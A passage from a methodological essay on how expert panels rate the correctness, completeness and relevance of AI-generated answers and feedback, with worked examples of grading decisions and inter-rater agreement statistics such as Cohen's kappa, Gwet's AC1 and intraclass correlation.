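Some of the errors were easy to notice, such as rejecting "0.3021 euros" because the model solution gave the amount as 30 cents. Others were false explanations in convincing language, such as feedback that confused ordinal variables, which have ordered categories, with nominal variables, which don't. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about the convincing errors because students may absorb them without noticing.

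However, a student who was unsure about the euros might have believed the feedback. The published counts also imply that about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers, where students most needed help, was flawed, compared with less than 3% of the feedback on right answers. An error that a good student would notice may therefore still be serious for the student who receives it.

The figure of 6.99% depends on how the researchers defined and counted errors. They included anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. For example, fourteen pieces of feedback showed one valid formula for the chi-squared statistic while explaining a different valid method. A stricter definition might have excluded these. Two of the 38 exam tasks produced 64 of the 167 flawed pieces of feedback. In one task, GPT-4 took values from the wrong table, and in the other it treated a yes-or-no variable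 (whether a household had children) as the number of children. There were therefore far fewer than 167 distinct mistakes. However, one researcher screened all the feedback and a second checked only what the first had flagged, so the count leaves out any errors the first researcher missed.

### A decision procedure

A panel could combine the four tests like this:

1. List every false statement and invalid step, including those in asides.
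2. If a statement is false only because a condition is missing, check whether the student can see the condition in the question, the course material or another part of the answer. If so, treat it as an omission and rate it under completeness. If no errors remain on the list, the answer is fully correct.
3. For each remaining error, write down what a student would learn from it. If this is a false rule or idea that could affect other problems, the error is conceptual and the answer is incorrect.
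4. Otherwise, correct the error and follow its effects through the later steps. If the argument no longer works, the answer is incorrect.
5. If the argument works but the original error led to a wrong conclusion, decide whether this student could notice. If not, the answer is incorrect.
6. In all other cases, the answer is mostly correct.

Under this procedure, an answer with a slip can never reach the top level, and a slip can make an answer incorrect even if it isn't a conceptual error. Panels could reasonably choose other rules. For example, some teachers would rate an answer mostly correct if its only conceptual error was in an aside that the main argument didn't use. A panel may also want to limit the number of slips, since five small ones can make an explanation impossible to follow. If raters record which step decided each rating, other researchers can regroup the results under their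 own rules.

### One question and four answers

Suppose a student asks, "Why does the sum of (1/2)ⁿ from *n* = 1 equal 1?" A good explanation starts with the first *N* terms:

*S* = 1/2 + 1/4 + … + (1/2)ᴺ

Half of *S* is 1/4 + 1/8 + … + (1/2)ᴺ⁺¹. Subtracting this from *S* cancels the terms that the two sums share and leaves *S*/2 = 1/2 − (1/2)ᴺ⁺¹. Doubling gives *S* = 1 − (1/2)ᴺ. As *N* grows, (1/2)ᴺ approaches zero, so *S* approaches 1.

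The table shows the ratings four AI answers would get under the procedure. It uses the calculus panel's levels and leaves completeness blank for incorrect answers, much as the physicians' study did.

| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, but a slip gives 2 | Mostly correct | Complete | Clear and focused |
| Reaches 1 "because the terms go to zero" | Incorrect | – | Clear and focused |
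| Uses a formula without its condition, which the course notes state | Fully correct | Partially complete | Clear and focused |
| Right but long | Fully correct | Complete | Verbose but relevant |

The answer with the slip uses the subtraction argument but doubles 1/2 to get 2 instead of 1, and concludes that the sum is 2. Once the rater corrects that line, the argument works, and the student learns no false rule. The student can also tell that something is wrong, because the question already gives the sum as 1. If the student had asked "What is the sum?", the slip would have been much harder to notice, and the answer might have counted as incorrect.

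Under the calculus panel's rule, instructors could defend any of the three ratings for this answer. One might tolerate the slip and choose "fully correct", another might call it a minor issue and choose "mostly correct", and a third might choose "incorrect" because an explanation that ends in 2 could confuse a student who wants to know why the sum is 1.

An answer could also reach 2 by starting the series at *n* = 0, which adds an extra term of 1. This may be another slip if the answer only uses the wrong first term, but an answer that explains that all such series begin with 1 teaches a false rule. Raters can't know why the model made the mistake, so they should judge what a student would learn from the text.

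The answer "because the terms go to zero" gives the right value for a wrong reason. A series whose terms go to zero can still have an infinite sum, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Even when the sum is finite, knowing that the terms go to zero doesn't determine its value. The terms (1/3)ⁿ also go to zero, and their sum from *n* = 1 is 1/2. A student who believes the explanation will make mistakes with other series, and is unlikely to notice the problem because the final value is right. Software that checked only the final value would accept this answer and reject the one with the slip, even though the rejected answer teaches the student much more.

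The answer with the missing condition reads: "A geometric series adds up to *a*/(1 − *r*), where *a* is the first term and *r* is the ratio. Here both are 1/2, so the sum is 1." The formula works only when *r* is below 1 in absolute value. For 2 + 4 + 8 + …, it gives −2. If the lecture notes beside the question state the condition, the procedure treats its absence from the answer as an omission. The omission still matters because the student asked why the sum is 1, and the remainder (1/2)ᴺ vanishes only because the ratio is below 1.

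If the notes don't state the condition, the answer gives a false general rule, and raters following the procedure mark it incorrect. Many teachers would find this harsh, and "mostly correct" is also defensible if the rubric covers the case. The rating also depends on the exact wording. "For a ratio of 1/2, the sum is *a*/(1 − *r*)" makes no false claim about other series, so only its completeness is in doubt.

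The long answer gives the subtraction argument, describes cutting a square into halves, quarters and eighths, derives the general formula with its condition, and compares the series with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. All of it is true. The square may help a student who can't imagine how infinitely many numbers add up to 1, but a student who has lost track of one line in a proof would have to search for it among four explanations. Raters can't tell from the question which kind of student asked it, so they may well disagree about relevance.

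### Severity in published schemes

Published schemes treat these flaws differently. Some of the placements in this table are interpretations, because the level descriptions leave room for doubt.

| Scheme | Arithmetic slip | One conceptual error | Right but long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barghorn and colleagues, instructors | Fully or mostly correct | Mostly correct or incorrect | Lower relevance |
| Barghorn and colleagues, AI judge | Mostly correct | Incorrect | Fully correct |
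| Frieder and colleagues, 1 to 5 | Probably 4 | 2 to 4 | 5, with a warning |
| Collins and colleagues, 0 to 6 | 4 or 5 | Probably 3 | 6, perhaps less helpful |
| Johnson and colleagues, 1 to 6 | Probably 5 | Depends on how much is wrong | 6, with top completeness |

Frieder and colleagues recorded the type of error separately from the score. Raters had to add at least one error code to every score from 2 to 4. The codes cover missing information, wrong computations, missing proof steps, overlooked special cases, unsupported inferences and circular arguments. In one example, ChatGPT denied a true theorem and offered a counterexample that didn't work. The rater gave the answer a 2 and added three codes, including one for an unsupported inference. The codes identify what went wrong, but they don't determine the score. The "terms go to zero" answer contains an unsupported inference, yet one rater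 might give it a 2 for its useless argument and another a 4 for its correct value.

Collins and colleagues recorded helpfulness separately from correctness. The two usually rose together, but one GPT-4 reply scored only 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, and 4 out of 6 for helpfulness. It had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned a theorem the user needed. Some completely correct replies scored only 3 for helpfulness, for example because they were too long. With a separate helpfulness rating, raters can give credit for a good idea in a faulty proof. But people with mathematical training may find it easier than a beginner would to take the good idea and leave the errors, even when they try to think like a beginner.

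The physicians' scale measures how much of an answer is correct, which may not match how serious its errors are. Suppose an answer about a medicine has nine true statements and gives a dose ten times too high. It is "nearly all correct" by quantity, but following it could be dangerous. The "terms go to zero" answer has a similar problem because a rater could count the true value and the false reason as equal parts. Other studies have adopted the physicians' scales. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* is one of them, and it defined an incomplete answer as one that omits important information.

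Mathematics competitions often use a longer scale. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, marks each solution from 0 to 7, so graders can reward partial progress and deduct only a point or so for a small flaw in a complete proof. This suits a competition, where the aim is to measure what the contestant achieved, but is less suitable for tutoring. A nearly complete proof with one false step could earn more points than an accurate explanation that stops halfway, even though a student might learn something false from the proof.

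### How merging levels changes a headline

Studies often reduce a rating scale with several levels to a single percentage of successful answers. Researchers may count only the top level as a success or include the level below it. This choice can affect that percentage more than any difference between two models.

| Rating | Top level only | Top two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus answers, correctness | 75.3% | 87.3% |
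| Calculus answers, completeness | 64.0% | 78.7% |
| Calculus answers, relevance | 33.3% | 76.7% |
| Physicians' questions, accuracy | 39.4% | 57.8% |
| Pituitary tumour questions, accuracy | 55.8% | 82.4% |

The figures for relevance differ the most. A writer could accurately report either that only a third of the calculus model's answers were clear and focused or that more than three-quarters were relevant.

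The label for the merged group also matters. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* grouped correct answers with "partially correct but usable" ones and called them all "reliable". *ChatGPT provides acceptable responses to patient questions regarding common shoulder pathology* counted an answer as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 6 for accuracy and 2 out of 3 for completeness. Every answer met both thresholds, but agreement between the raters on accuracy was poor.

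Merging categories can even change which model wins. Suppose model A gives 70 fully correct, 5 mostly correct and 25 incorrect answers, while model B gives 60, 30 and 10. Model A is ahead if only fully correct answers count, and model B is ahead if mostly correct answers count too. Researchers who use an average instead still have to decide how many points a mostly correct answer is worth. An average can also hide how many answers are wrong. On the scale from 1 to 5 that Frieder and colleagues used, a model could reach the pass mark, an average of 3.5, with half its answers perfect (5) and the other half entirely wrong (2).

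A similar choice arises when several people rate each answer. In *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*, six physicians rated the correctness of 25 answers. Of their 150 ratings, 23% were "bad" or "very bad", but 13 of the 25 answers received at least one such rating. The second figure may be more useful to readers worried about errors that most raters miss, although one unusually strict physician may have given some of those low ratings.

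Researchers should decide which levels to merge before they see the results, and publish the percentage for every level so that readers can merge them differently. In the calculus study, the meaning of both possible headline figures also depends on how the instructors read the correctness rule. The 75.3% of answers rated fully correct should contain no conceptual errors that the raters noticed, but may include some with arithmetic slips. The 87.3% rated fully or mostly correct would include any answers with arithmetic slips, whichever of the two ratings the instructors gave them, but may also include answers with a conceptual error.

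## Calculating agreement between raters

Two raters who mark nearly every answer "fully correct" will usually agree, even if neither has read the answers carefully. Percent agreement counts all of these matches. Statisticians have therefore designed coefficients that compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. But they disagree about how much agreement to expect by chance, so agreement on the same ratings can look mediocre under one formula and excellent under another.

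### Two teachers and 50 answers

Suppose two teachers, A and B, rate the correctness of the same 50 AI answers.

| | B: fully correct | B: mostly correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fully correct | 34 | 3 | 0 | 37 |
| A: mostly correct | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| A: incorrect | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 8 | 6 | 50 |

The raters chose the same level for 34 + 4 + 5 = 43 of the 50 answers, so percent agreement is 0.86. Percent agreement can be calculated for any set of categories, but it doesn't correct for agreement that would occur by chance.

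*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, makes that allowance for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Imagine that each teacher kept the same totals but handed out the ratings at random. Both would then choose "fully correct" for 37/50 × 36/50, or 53%, of the answers. Adding the matches on the other two levels gives the chance agreement, *p*ₑ:

*p*ₑ = (37 × 36 + 7 × 8 + 6 × 6) / 50² = 0.57

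Kappa is the observed agreement above this baseline, *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.67

A negative kappa means that the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

Plain kappa counts "fully correct" against "mostly correct" as just as bad a disagreement as "fully correct" against "incorrect". *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses, so it suits levels with a natural order. If two ratings are *d* levels apart on a three-level scale, linear weights give a credit of 1 − *d*/2 and quadratic weights give 1 − (*d*/2)². All seven disagreements in the table are one level apart, so each earns half a point under linear weights and three-quarters under quadratic ones. The formula then uses average credit in place of exact matches, both for the observed ratings and for the random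 ones:

Linear: (0.93 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.77

Quadratic: (0.965 − 0.761) / (1 − 0.761) = 0.85

Quadratic weights count small gaps lightly and large ones heavily, so they can also lower the agreement score. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports agreement between two annotators' counts on one measure as 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic ones.

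Both sets of weights treat the levels as equally spaced. That is doubtful for correctness, where a "mostly correct" answer may contain an arithmetic slip and an "incorrect" one a conceptual error. Researchers can choose their own weights. If the two teachers get half credit for disagreements between the top two levels and none for disagreements between the bottom two, weighted kappa is 0.72.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1*, which suits categories without an order and uses a different estimate of chance agreement. For *k* levels, where π₁, π₂ and so on are each level's share of both teachers' ratings combined, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula as:

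*p*ₑ = [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + …] / (*k* − 1)

The three shares here are 0.73, 0.15 and 0.12, so the baseline is only 0.215. AC1 is (0.86 − 0.215) / (1 − 0.215) = 0.82.

The two teachers' ratings produce five different agreement scores because the formulas differ in whether they give partial credit for close ratings and in how much they correct for chance agreement.

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
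|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.86 | How often the teachers chose the same level |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | How far exact matches exceed those from shuffling each teacher's ratings |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.77 | The same, with half credit for ratings one level apart |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.85 | The same, with three-quarters credit for ratings one level apart |
| AC1 | 0.82 | How far exact matches exceed an estimate of lucky matches between raters who sometimes guess |

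If a course posts only answers rated "fully correct" and doesn't edit them, raters need to agree on the exact level, so unweighted kappa is more relevant than weighted kappa. Weighted kappa is reasonable when researchers convert the levels to points and compare two models' averages, because a one-level disagreement changes an average less than a two-level one.

### Larger panels and numerical scores

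*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters and unordered categories. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If four of five raters choose "fully correct" and the fifth chooses "incorrect", six of the ten pairs agree. The average of these shares over all items is *p*ₒ, and the sum of the squares of each level's overall share of ratings is *p*ₑ. The standard version requires the same number of ratings for every item. For the two teachers, it gives 0.67, the same as Cohen's kappa to two decimal places, because their totals are so similar.

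*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. The two teachers' alpha is 0.68 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.85 if each counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the ratings. Thomas and colleagues note that alpha can handle any number of raters, several types of data and missing ratings. It therefore suits the calculus study, in which some answers had five raters and others two. Answers with only one rater would not contribute to alpha.

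The *intraclass correlation* suits numerical scores, such as marks out of 10. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

If "fully correct", "mostly correct" and "incorrect" score 2, 1 and 0, the two teachers' intraclass correlation is 0.86. This is close to quadratic-weighted kappa because both penalise squared distances. The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give different values. The 0.86 is for a single teacher's score, while the average of the two teachers' scores is more reliable, at 0.92. Some versions also ignore a steady difference in strictness between raters. A paper should therefore name the version it uses, as *From Judgments to Issues* does with "two-way random-effects, absolute-agreement, single-measures".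 This means that the raters stand for a larger group of possible raters, differences in strictness count against agreement, and the result applies to one rater's score.

### When most answers get the same rating

Kappa can be very low even when raters nearly always agree. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. For the second attribute, "undefined" would be more accurate, because when every rating is the same, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

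In a less extreme case, two careful teachers judge only whether each answer is correct. Each is right 95% of the time, for both correct and incorrect answers, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows their agreement when they rate AI systems of different quality.

| Share of answers that are correct | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Chance that an "incorrect" rating is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
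| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 99% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The teachers are equally skilled and match equally often in every row. Kappa falls because random ratings would match more often when nearly all of them are "correct", which leaves less room for improvement on chance. Statisticians call this the *kappa paradox*. The last column shows what the fall means in practice. If an AI system gets 99 of 100 answers right, most of a teacher's "incorrect" ratings will be false alarms, and a second teacher will reject most of them. As AI systems make fewer mathematical errors, panels will run into this problem more often.

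In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 of the papers. They agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the human reviewers' criticisms were correct, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81.

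In the published counts, both scientists called 470 of the 568 human criticisms correct and 11 incorrect, and they split on the other 87. They gave 109 "incorrect" ratings in all, 22 of them for criticisms that both called incorrect. So when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did too 20% of the time. About 10% would be expected by chance. The increase from 10% to 20% is about 12% of the distance from 10% to 100%, which is why kappa is 0.12.

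For the AI reviewers' criticisms, percent agreement was 87.6% and AC1 was 0.84, both barely higher than for the human criticisms, but kappa was much higher, at 0.47. When one scientist called an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed 54% of the time. The scientists were therefore much better at agreeing on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were, a difference that barely shows in percent agreement and AC1. They may have agreed more because the AI reviewers had to state one main point and support it with quotations, while the human criticisms were ordinary paragraphs.

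The survey's wording may also have caused some of the splits. The scientists had to judge whether the *main point* of a criticism was correct, but the "Not Correct" option covered any criticism with at least one incorrect component. A criticism with a sound main point and a false detail therefore fit both "Correct" and "Not Correct". The scientists had no training session in which they could have noticed this.

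Kappas from different scales are hard to compare because kappa depends on how the ratings are distributed as well as how often raters agree. The scientists agreed 88% of the time on whether a criticism had enough evidence, and 60% of the time on its significance. But kappa was lower for evidence (0.12) than for significance (0.31), because they rated the evidence sufficient for the great majority of criticisms, while their significance ratings were more spread out.

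### AC1 as a remedy

Kim and colleagues used AC1 as their main chance-corrected measure because their ratings were so skewed. The argument for doing so goes back to *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008). In one of its examples, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, and they disagree about the other seven. Percent agreement is 94%, but kappa is −0.02. AC1 is 0.94, which is closer to most people's impression of the data.

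Kappa is also unstable in such cases. If the raters had agreed that the trait was absent in two of the seven disputed people, one from each side of the dispute, kappa would have jumped to 0.43, while AC1 would have risen only to 0.96. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which, with several raters and two categories, AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The researchers therefore recommended AC1 for small, skewed samples.

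AC1 can still be low enough to reveal a badly defined criterion. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts judged AI answers to questions from the public. AC1 was 0.83 for whether an answer had an appropriate scope but only 0.29 for whether it was fit to publish. Both figures are rough because few answers had more than one rating.

The main objection to AC1 is to how it estimates chance agreement. Gwet assumed that raters either know the right category or guess, and that with two categories a guess is equally likely to be either. When at least one rater guesses, the two ratings therefore match half the time. The formula estimates how often raters guess from how evenly their ratings are split between the categories. It treats a 50–50 split as guessing on every item and a 95–5 split as guessing on 19% of items.

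However, an even split is weak evidence of guessing, since half the answers may really be wrong. A lopsided split is also weak evidence of knowledge, so AC1 can be as high for raters who don't read the answers as for careful ones. For example, two raters who independently mark a random 95% of the answers "correct" without reading them will match 90.5% of the time. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is about 0.90. The two careful teachers in the second row of the table above also match 90.5% of the time, and their AC1 is slightly lower, at 0.89.

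With two categories, AC1's baseline is the probability that two random ratings differ, while kappa's is the probability that they match. For the human peer reviews, these probabilities are 0.17 and 0.83. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 therefore changes what researchers measure rather than fixing a faulty measurement.

Raters can have similar AC1 values but differ greatly in how often they agree that something is incorrect. The worked table and the peer-review study have almost the same percent agreement (86% and 84.7%) and AC1 (0.82 and 0.81). But 10 of the teachers' 12 "incorrect" ratings were on answers both teachers rated incorrect, compared with 22 of the scientists' 109. The comparison is loose because the teachers had three levels and the scientists had two. Even so, the teachers' ratings would be much more useful for catching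 errors.

AC1 is therefore worth publishing with kappa, but not instead of it. The full table of ratings is better than either, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it and check how often raters agreed on the rare category. For a five-person panel, researchers could publish the number of raters who chose each level for each answer.

### What the calculus panel's 92% could mean

Barghorn and colleagues report 92% agreement on correctness for the 50 shared questions, but they don't define agreement or correct for chance. Readers can make a rough correction from the overall results, in which 75.3% of answers were fully correct, 12% mostly correct and 12.7% incorrect. The figures below, which don't appear in the paper, illustrate how much the correction depends on the definition of agreement. They assume that chance agreement is what five independent ratings drawn from those shares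 would produce.

| What counts as agreement | Chance agreement | 92% after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructors match, averaged over all pairs | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| At least three of the five match | 0.93 | Below 0 |
| At least four of the five match | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| All five match | 0.24 | 0.89 |

The chance agreement for pairs is 0.753² + 0.12² + 0.127². For the other rows, it is the sum of the probabilities that enough of the five instructors choose the same level. The proportions 0.753, 0.12 and 0.127 come from all 150 answers, and the 50 shared answers may have had a somewhat different mix of levels.

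If agreement required only three of the five raters, the panel agreed on correctness no more often than random ratings would have. The same is nearly true for the other scales, where chance alone would produce a majority on about 84% of questions for completeness and between 61% and 67% for relevance, and the published figures are 86% and 62%. It's hard to believe that five experienced calculus teachers did no better than chance on all three scales, so the researchers probably used a stricter definition, such as four out of five or unanimity. They may instead have averaged agreement over pairs of raters, but this is unlikely because every published percentage fits a whole number of questions.

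If the figures refer to pairs, the corrected agreement is about 0.80 for correctness and roughly 0.43 for relevance. The relevance figure is less exact because the paper doesn't give separate shares for the two lowest relevance levels. Despite this imprecision, chance agreement inflating the correctness figure can't explain the instructors' difficulty with relevance.

The small number of questions also adds uncertainty. If the panel agreed on 46 of 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from about 81% to 97%. If those percentages are read as agreement between pairs of raters, the agreement corrected for chance is between roughly 0.53 and 0.92.

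Barghorn and colleagues offer their narrow bootstrap intervals as a sign of consistent ratings, but if the intervals come from resampling the questions, they don't measure agreement between raters. Their width would depend only on the percentage and the number of questions, and the interval around 75.3% would extend about seven points either way. A panel that agreed on every answer would get the same interval as one that disagreed about every answer but ended up with the same 113 marked fully correct. The interval for correctness should be slightly narrower than the one for completeness (about eight points either way), but only because 75% is further from 50% than 64% is.

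The researchers could have repeatedly resampled the 50 shared questions and recalculated agreement each time to find out how consistent the instructors were, but the result would describe only these five people. Most agreement studies are meant to apply to other raters too, as Gwet points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), but the variance formulas available at the time accounted only for the choice of items. With five instructors, any estimate of how much another panel might differ would be very rough.

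### Fixed thresholds

Many researchers judge a coefficient by the labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide. Others have used such divisions to set minimum acceptable values. Thomas and colleagues found recommended minimums for kappa ranging from 0.4 to 0.8. One protocol for observing student engagement requires trainees to reach 0.6 with a certified trainer before they collect data.

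A pass mark means little without a specified coefficient. The two teachers' kappa of 0.67 passes at 0.6 but fails at 0.8, while their AC1 and quadratic-weighted kappa pass at both. Gwet also designed AC2, a weighted version of AC1. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of how to classify personal data in software, used AC2 with quadratic weights as part of its test of whether ratings were reliable enough. The same version would give the two teachers 0.94, so a team could raise its reported agreement from 0.67 to 0.94 by changing only the coefficient.

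Kim and colleagues applied the Landis and Koch verbal labels to both coefficients, so agreement on the human reviews was "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels for AC1 because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

Samples are also often too small to show whether a panel's kappa is above or below a threshold. With 50 answers, the 95% interval around the teachers' kappa of 0.67 runs from about 0.45 to 0.90, which includes both the 0.6 and 0.8 thresholds.

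Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, object to using agreement to decide whether educational data is acceptable. They argue that high agreement can hide shallow ratings and that disagreement may reflect real ambiguity. The 2026 paper by Thomas and colleagues builds on this argument and proposes that researchers use disagreement diagnostically. They would find out which items the raters disagreed about and why, then clarify the rubric, retrain the raters or accept that an item has more than one reasonable rating.

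This would work well for the two teachers. Five of their seven disagreements are between "fully correct" and "mostly correct". If those five answers all contain arithmetic slips, the rubric probably needs a clearer rule about slips. If they have nothing in common, one teacher may be missing errors. Kappa is 0.67 in both cases, so with a pass mark of 0.6 the team could move on without examining the disagreements.

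Sometimes agreement is low because the task itself is too hard. *Beyond Agreement* describes experiments by Henkel and Hills in which raters chose the better of two student responses instead of categorizing each one. For short answers about reading, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and accuracy rose by 13%. The accuracy result matters more because it shows that the raters weren't just agreeing on the same mistakes.

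Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. In a study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts checked disputed labels, such as whether a text was consistent with the facts, and then discussed the cases they disagreed on. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after the discussion. *Beyond Agreement* presents this as an improvement in reliability, but people who have just settled their differences will naturally agree more. Although the discussion may well have produced better labels, only the 0.486 measures how closely two experts agree when they work alone.

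There is still a good case for a minimum standard of agreement, because without one researchers can describe any amount of disagreement as productive ambiguity. That description is reasonable when one teacher finds a hint helpful and another finds it too revealing. It is much less convincing for correctness, since a step in a proof can't be both valid and invalid. If experts often disagree about correctness, some of them are missing errors or using the scale differently, and either problem makes the final percentage hard to trust.

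Inconsistent ratings also make differences between AI systems harder to see. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, half of the variation in scores does not come from differences between the answers. A true difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two models would then appear as about 0.35, and a study would need roughly twice as many answers to detect it. Thomas and colleagues write that a few clear cases on which raters agree may be enough for training teachers, but that persistently low agreement is a risk when people need stable estimates.

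A sensible minimum for agreement would therefore depend on how the ratings will be used. Researchers should choose the coefficient and the pass mark before they see any results, and apply them to ratings made before the raters discuss the answers. They should also check the lower end of the confidence interval against the pass mark, which will often mean having more answers rated twice. For a course forum, the most useful standard may be a limit on how often one instructor would approve an answer that another would call incorrect, rather than a coefficient, because that is mainly what staff need to know.

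## Shared subsets, double annotation and rater severity

Researchers can measure agreement only on answers that at least two people have rated, and rating an answer again takes time that an expert could have spent on a new one. When choosing the calculus model, the course instructor needed a little over five minutes per answer. At that pace, 150 answers would take each member of a panel 13 hours, and the panel's survey had twice as many scales as the instructor's. Most studies therefore have several people rate some of the answers and one person rate the others.

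### Four ways to divide the answers

The table shows what four common designs would require for 150 answers.

| Design | Total ratings | Ratings per person | Answers shared by each pair of raters | Answers with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters, everyone rates everything | 750 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Five raters, 50 shared answers, 100 single | 350 | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Five raters in rotating pairs | 300 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
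| Two raters, 30 double-annotated answers, 120 single | 180 | 90 | 30 | 120 |

If every rater rates every answer, researchers can compare any two raters on the whole set, and each answer gets the same number of ratings. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) calls this design the best for measurement but rarely practical.

With a shared subset, researchers can still compare all five raters on the same answers, for less than half the work. But only one rater scores each of the other 100 answers, so any error that rater misses stays in the results.

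Rotating pairs give every answer a second reader for even less work. Each of the ten possible pairs shares only 15 answers, which is enough to estimate agreement across the panel but not to learn much about any one pair. The pairs have to rotate because if A always works with B, and C with D, nobody can tell whether C and D gave lower ratings because they are stricter or because they received worse answers.

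A double-annotated sample followed by solo rating suits projects with only two raters. The sample shows how closely the two agree, but if one is stricter than the other, there is no third rater to help determine which of them is unusual.

### The calculus design

Barghorn and colleagues don't say how many instructors rated the 75 answers outside the shared and double-annotated subsets. On one reading, each of these had one rater:

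50 × 5 + 25 × 2 + 75 × 1 = 375 ratings

That is an average of 75 ratings per instructor, half the number needed to rate every answer. The numbers fit this reading. If each instructor rated the 50 shared answers and 25 more, the panel had 125 further ratings for the other 100 answers, exactly enough to rate each once and 25 of them twice. But the workload may have been uneven, and the course instructor may have rated all 75 answers that had only one rater.

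An answer with five ratings provides ten pairwise comparisons, so the shared subset provides 500, or 50 for each pair of instructors. The double-annotated subset adds 25, or two or three for each pair if the instructors rotated. Answers rated only once add none. The 500 comparisons provide much less information than comparisons from 500 separate answers would, because one ambiguous answer can cause disagreement in several of its ten comparisons.

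With the same 375 ratings, the researchers could have given 75 answers to two instructors and 75 to three. Each pair of instructors would have had about 30 answers in common instead of 52 or 53, but every answer would have been rated by at least two instructors. Since the instructors worried most about subtle errors, this might have been a better use of their time.

### When agreement on a subset applies to the other answers

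Agreement on the shared answers is good evidence about the single-rated answers only if the two groups are similar. The simplest way to make them similar is to choose the shared answers at random. The calculus panel's shared subset seems to have contained 15 easy, 20 medium and 15 hard questions, which looks more like deliberate balancing than a random draw.

Deliberately balancing the levels does little harm if researchers weight the results to match the full set. Suppose 60% of all 150 questions were medium and the rest were split evenly between the other levels. Agreement would then be 93% instead of 92% on correctness, and 63% instead of 62% on relevance. Picking the questions within each level by hand would do more harm, since people tend to choose clear or interesting examples.

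The raters also have to apply the same standards to the shared answers and the rest. They may take more care over answers they know their colleagues will see. They may also become stricter with practice or less attentive when tired, so agreement measured in the first week may not hold in the third. Researchers can reduce both problems by leaving the shared answers unlabeled and mixing them with the rest throughout the rating period.

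### Training and independent ratings

In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, Xia, Yuruk and colleagues (2026) double-annotated only a sample of their data. They compared two ways of instructing GPT-5.1 to comment on 207 middle-school students' explanations about gases, which produced 414 pieces of feedback. Two coders separately rated 20 pieces, then discussed every difference until they agreed. They then separately rated a random 20% of the feedback (probably 82 pieces, judging by the published percentages) and divided the rest equally, with one coder rating each piece. This took about 500 ratings, compared with 828 if both had rated everything.

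The coders agreed on 89% to 100% of the double-annotated sample, depending on the quality they were judging. They were right to take these figures from the sample rather than from the 20 training pieces, where they had reached 100% through discussion. After a discussion, the final ratings look the same whether one rater spotted a real error or deferred to a more confident colleague.

The original ratings matter because final results can leave out a disagreement between coders. The coders agreed on scientific correctness for 98.8% of the sample, so they differed on one piece of feedback, and one of them must have given it less than full marks. Yet all 414 pieces have full marks for correctness in the final results, and Xia and colleagues write that the coders identified no scientific misconceptions. Someone must have overruled or dropped the lower mark. That may well have been the right decision,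 but the paper doesn't explain it, and about four-fifths of the feedback had only one reader after training.

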